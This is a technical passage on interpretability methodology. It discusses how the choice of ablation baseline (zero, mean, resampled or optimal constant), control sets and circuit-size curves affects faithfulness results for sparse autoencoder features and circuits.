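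With a real model, gradient descent could also converge to a negative activation, which no encoder outputs. Li and Janson dealt with a similar problem for attention heads by allowing only constants that the head can write to the residual stream. For an SAE, the equivalent constraint would be that a* is at least zero.

### What no constant can fix

In the agreement example, the singular feature is 6 on singular subjects and 0 on plural ones. If a researcher ablates it but keeps the plural feature in the circuit, no constant replacement value is right for both kinds of subject. A value of 0 leaves singular subjects with neither feature, a value of 6 gives plural subjects both, and any value in between is wrong for all subjects.

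Replacing a feature's value without regard to the other features creates unnatural combinations. In statistical work on the importance of a model's inputs, the standard way to avoid this is to draw the replacement from the values that are plausible given the other inputs. Li and Janson point out that this rarely makes sense inside a network, where the other activations almost determine the missing one. Such a replacement may remove nothing, as when the plural feature is 0 and the only plausible value for the singular feature is 6, its original value.

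Li and Janson also describe a version with several constants, where each input gets the one that works best. With the two constants 0 and 6, the singular feature would have a loss of zero. This version tests a different claim, that the feature only sorts inputs into two classes, because the choice of constant gives the model the input's class.

### Does every question have its own baseline?

Some researchers hold that the question being asked determines the baseline. They would use zero to find out what a model needs in order to produce a behaviour from nothing, and average the metric over many resampled values to find out how a circuit performs on average when the rest of the model has information from unrelated inputs. On this view, mean ablation is only an approximation to that average that takes less compute, because it averages the activations first and runs the model once. The two can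 differ a lot. In the earlier case where later layers treat any activation above 3 as plural, mean ablation makes the model predict "are" every time, while resampling does so on only half of the draws.

Others think that for some experiments neither the mean nor resampling is clearly correct. A resampled value pushes the model towards a particular wrong answer, and averaging the loss over many draws doesn't remove this effect. In the two-input classifier, half of the draws give an infinite loss, so the average is infinite too, whereas a model that only lacked the information should have a loss of 0.69. A researcher who wants the model to behave as if it lacked the information has a reason to prefer the mean even when resampling takes no more compute, but the mean doesn't reliably produce that behavior either.

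Li and Janson's work supports both sides. They present the optimal constant as the unique answer to a precisely stated question, but acknowledge that there may be no rigorous way to show that any one measure of importance is the right one. The case for a unique answer is convincing when the question specifies what values the ablated parts should take. "Does this circuit explain the behaviour?" doesn't specify them, so two researchers can choose different values without either making a mistake.

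### Stating what the ablation did

Kousar and Zia (2026) study image classifiers, but their paper, *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, is a good example of how to state a reference set. They averaged each block's output over all positions in the first 256 images of a fixed random order. Because those images were also part of the test set, they scored everything again on 48,000 images outside any reference set, and no effect changed by more than 0.024 percentage points. Guo and colleagues chose features on 7,063 prompts and measured effects on 1,755 others.

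For SAE features, the treatment of the error term matters as much, and it can vary within one paper. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) keep the error when they zero groups of features. For single features, they leave the error out of both runs and compare the SAE's reconstruction with and without the feature. Both comparisons isolate the features, but the second measures a feature's effect in a model that the missing error has already changed.

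### Scoring under a second baseline

Repeating a test with another baseline takes little extra work and sometimes overturns the result. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that circuits had a small advantage on the band of inputs they came from. The advantage was statistically significant in every model under resampling, but in none under mean ablation. Under zero ablation it disappeared, and in two models it reversed. The paper concludes that the advantage came from the resampled values, not real specialisation.

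*Circuit Condensation* (2026) uses paired values throughout and also reports results with means. With means, two of its circuits for completing Python documentation score 0.00, while a third still scores 0.92. These results show that the first two circuits work only when the rest of the model receives values from a matching prompt, but they don't refute the circuits.

Agreement between baselines is also informative. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies a model that has seen examples of addition in which every answer is too high by one. Ablating a group of attention heads reduced off-by-one answers to 0% and raised ordinary answers to 100%, whether the replacement was zero, a mean or a value specific to the prompt. The means came from ordinary addition, so they did not contain the off-by-one signal.

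A second baseline is most useful when it could plausibly give a different result from the first. Hoang and colleagues selected features that were active on at least 90% of a task's prompts, then set them to zero. Setting those features to their mean over the same prompts would leave them near their usual values, so the measured effects might be much smaller.

### Showing every circuit size

A faithfulness score at one circuit size depends on a threshold that the researcher picked. Mueller and colleagues instead measure faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, and summarise the resulting curve in two ways. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and the circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1. A circuit with a faithfulness of 1.3 beats the full model, which raises the CPR but worsens the CMD, since the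 CMD measures how closely the circuit matches the full model's behaviour.

Both summaries give little weight to small circuits, because sizes below 1% make up a hundredth of the range and sizes from 50% to 100% make up half. A circuit of 100 features is about 0.02% of the 425,984 in Li and Subramani's dictionaries, which is below the smallest size on the list. Work on sparse features should therefore show the curve itself, with circuit size on a logarithmic scale.

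### Comparing with random edits

Ablating anything does some damage, so an ablation result needs a control. In *Circuit Condensation*, cutting every connection in the circuit for the Mary and John sentences lowered accuracy to 0.52, while cutting the same number of random connections left it at 0.98. *Decodability is Not Causality* likewise compares its chosen SAE features with an equal number of random ones.

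For sparse features, a random control set of the same size isn't enough. If 100 features out of 16,384 are active at a token, a random set of nine has about a 95% chance of containing no active features. Zeroing that set does nothing, so almost any set of active features will look important by comparison. Li and Subramani reduce this problem by drawing their control only from features that received a score on at least one training example. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) leaves silent features out of its effect sizes and reports their number separately.

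Hoang and colleagues go further and match each control set to the chosen features in number, firing frequency and average activation. On a task where the prompt assigns labels to groups of words, zeroing nine features of one SAE cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while zeroing 20 control sets left it at 93.6% on average. On a copying task with another SAE, zeroing five chosen features cut accuracy to 95.7% and zeroing the controls cut it to 98.3%, so zeroing similarly active features reproduced about 40% of the drop.

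Two edits with matched activity can still move the activation vector by different distances, because the directions in one set may overlap more than those in the other. Kousar and Zia match the size of the edit exactly. For each block, they compute the change that mean ablation would make, shuffle its entries, and add the shuffled version instead. In the smallest MambaVision model, ablating a block reduced accuracy by 0.34 percentage points on average, and the shuffled edits reduced it by almost exactly the same amount. In DeiT-Small, another image model, the real ablation reduced accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than the shuffled edits did. The damage in MambaVision therefore reflects mostly the size and location of the edit, and is weak evidence about what the block had computed.

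Shuffling can put large values into entries that are normally small. Kousar and Zia checked it against a version that flips signs at random, although the sign-flipping version leaves about half of the real edit in place. For an SAE, a more natural control would move the vector the same distance along the directions of other features active at the same token.
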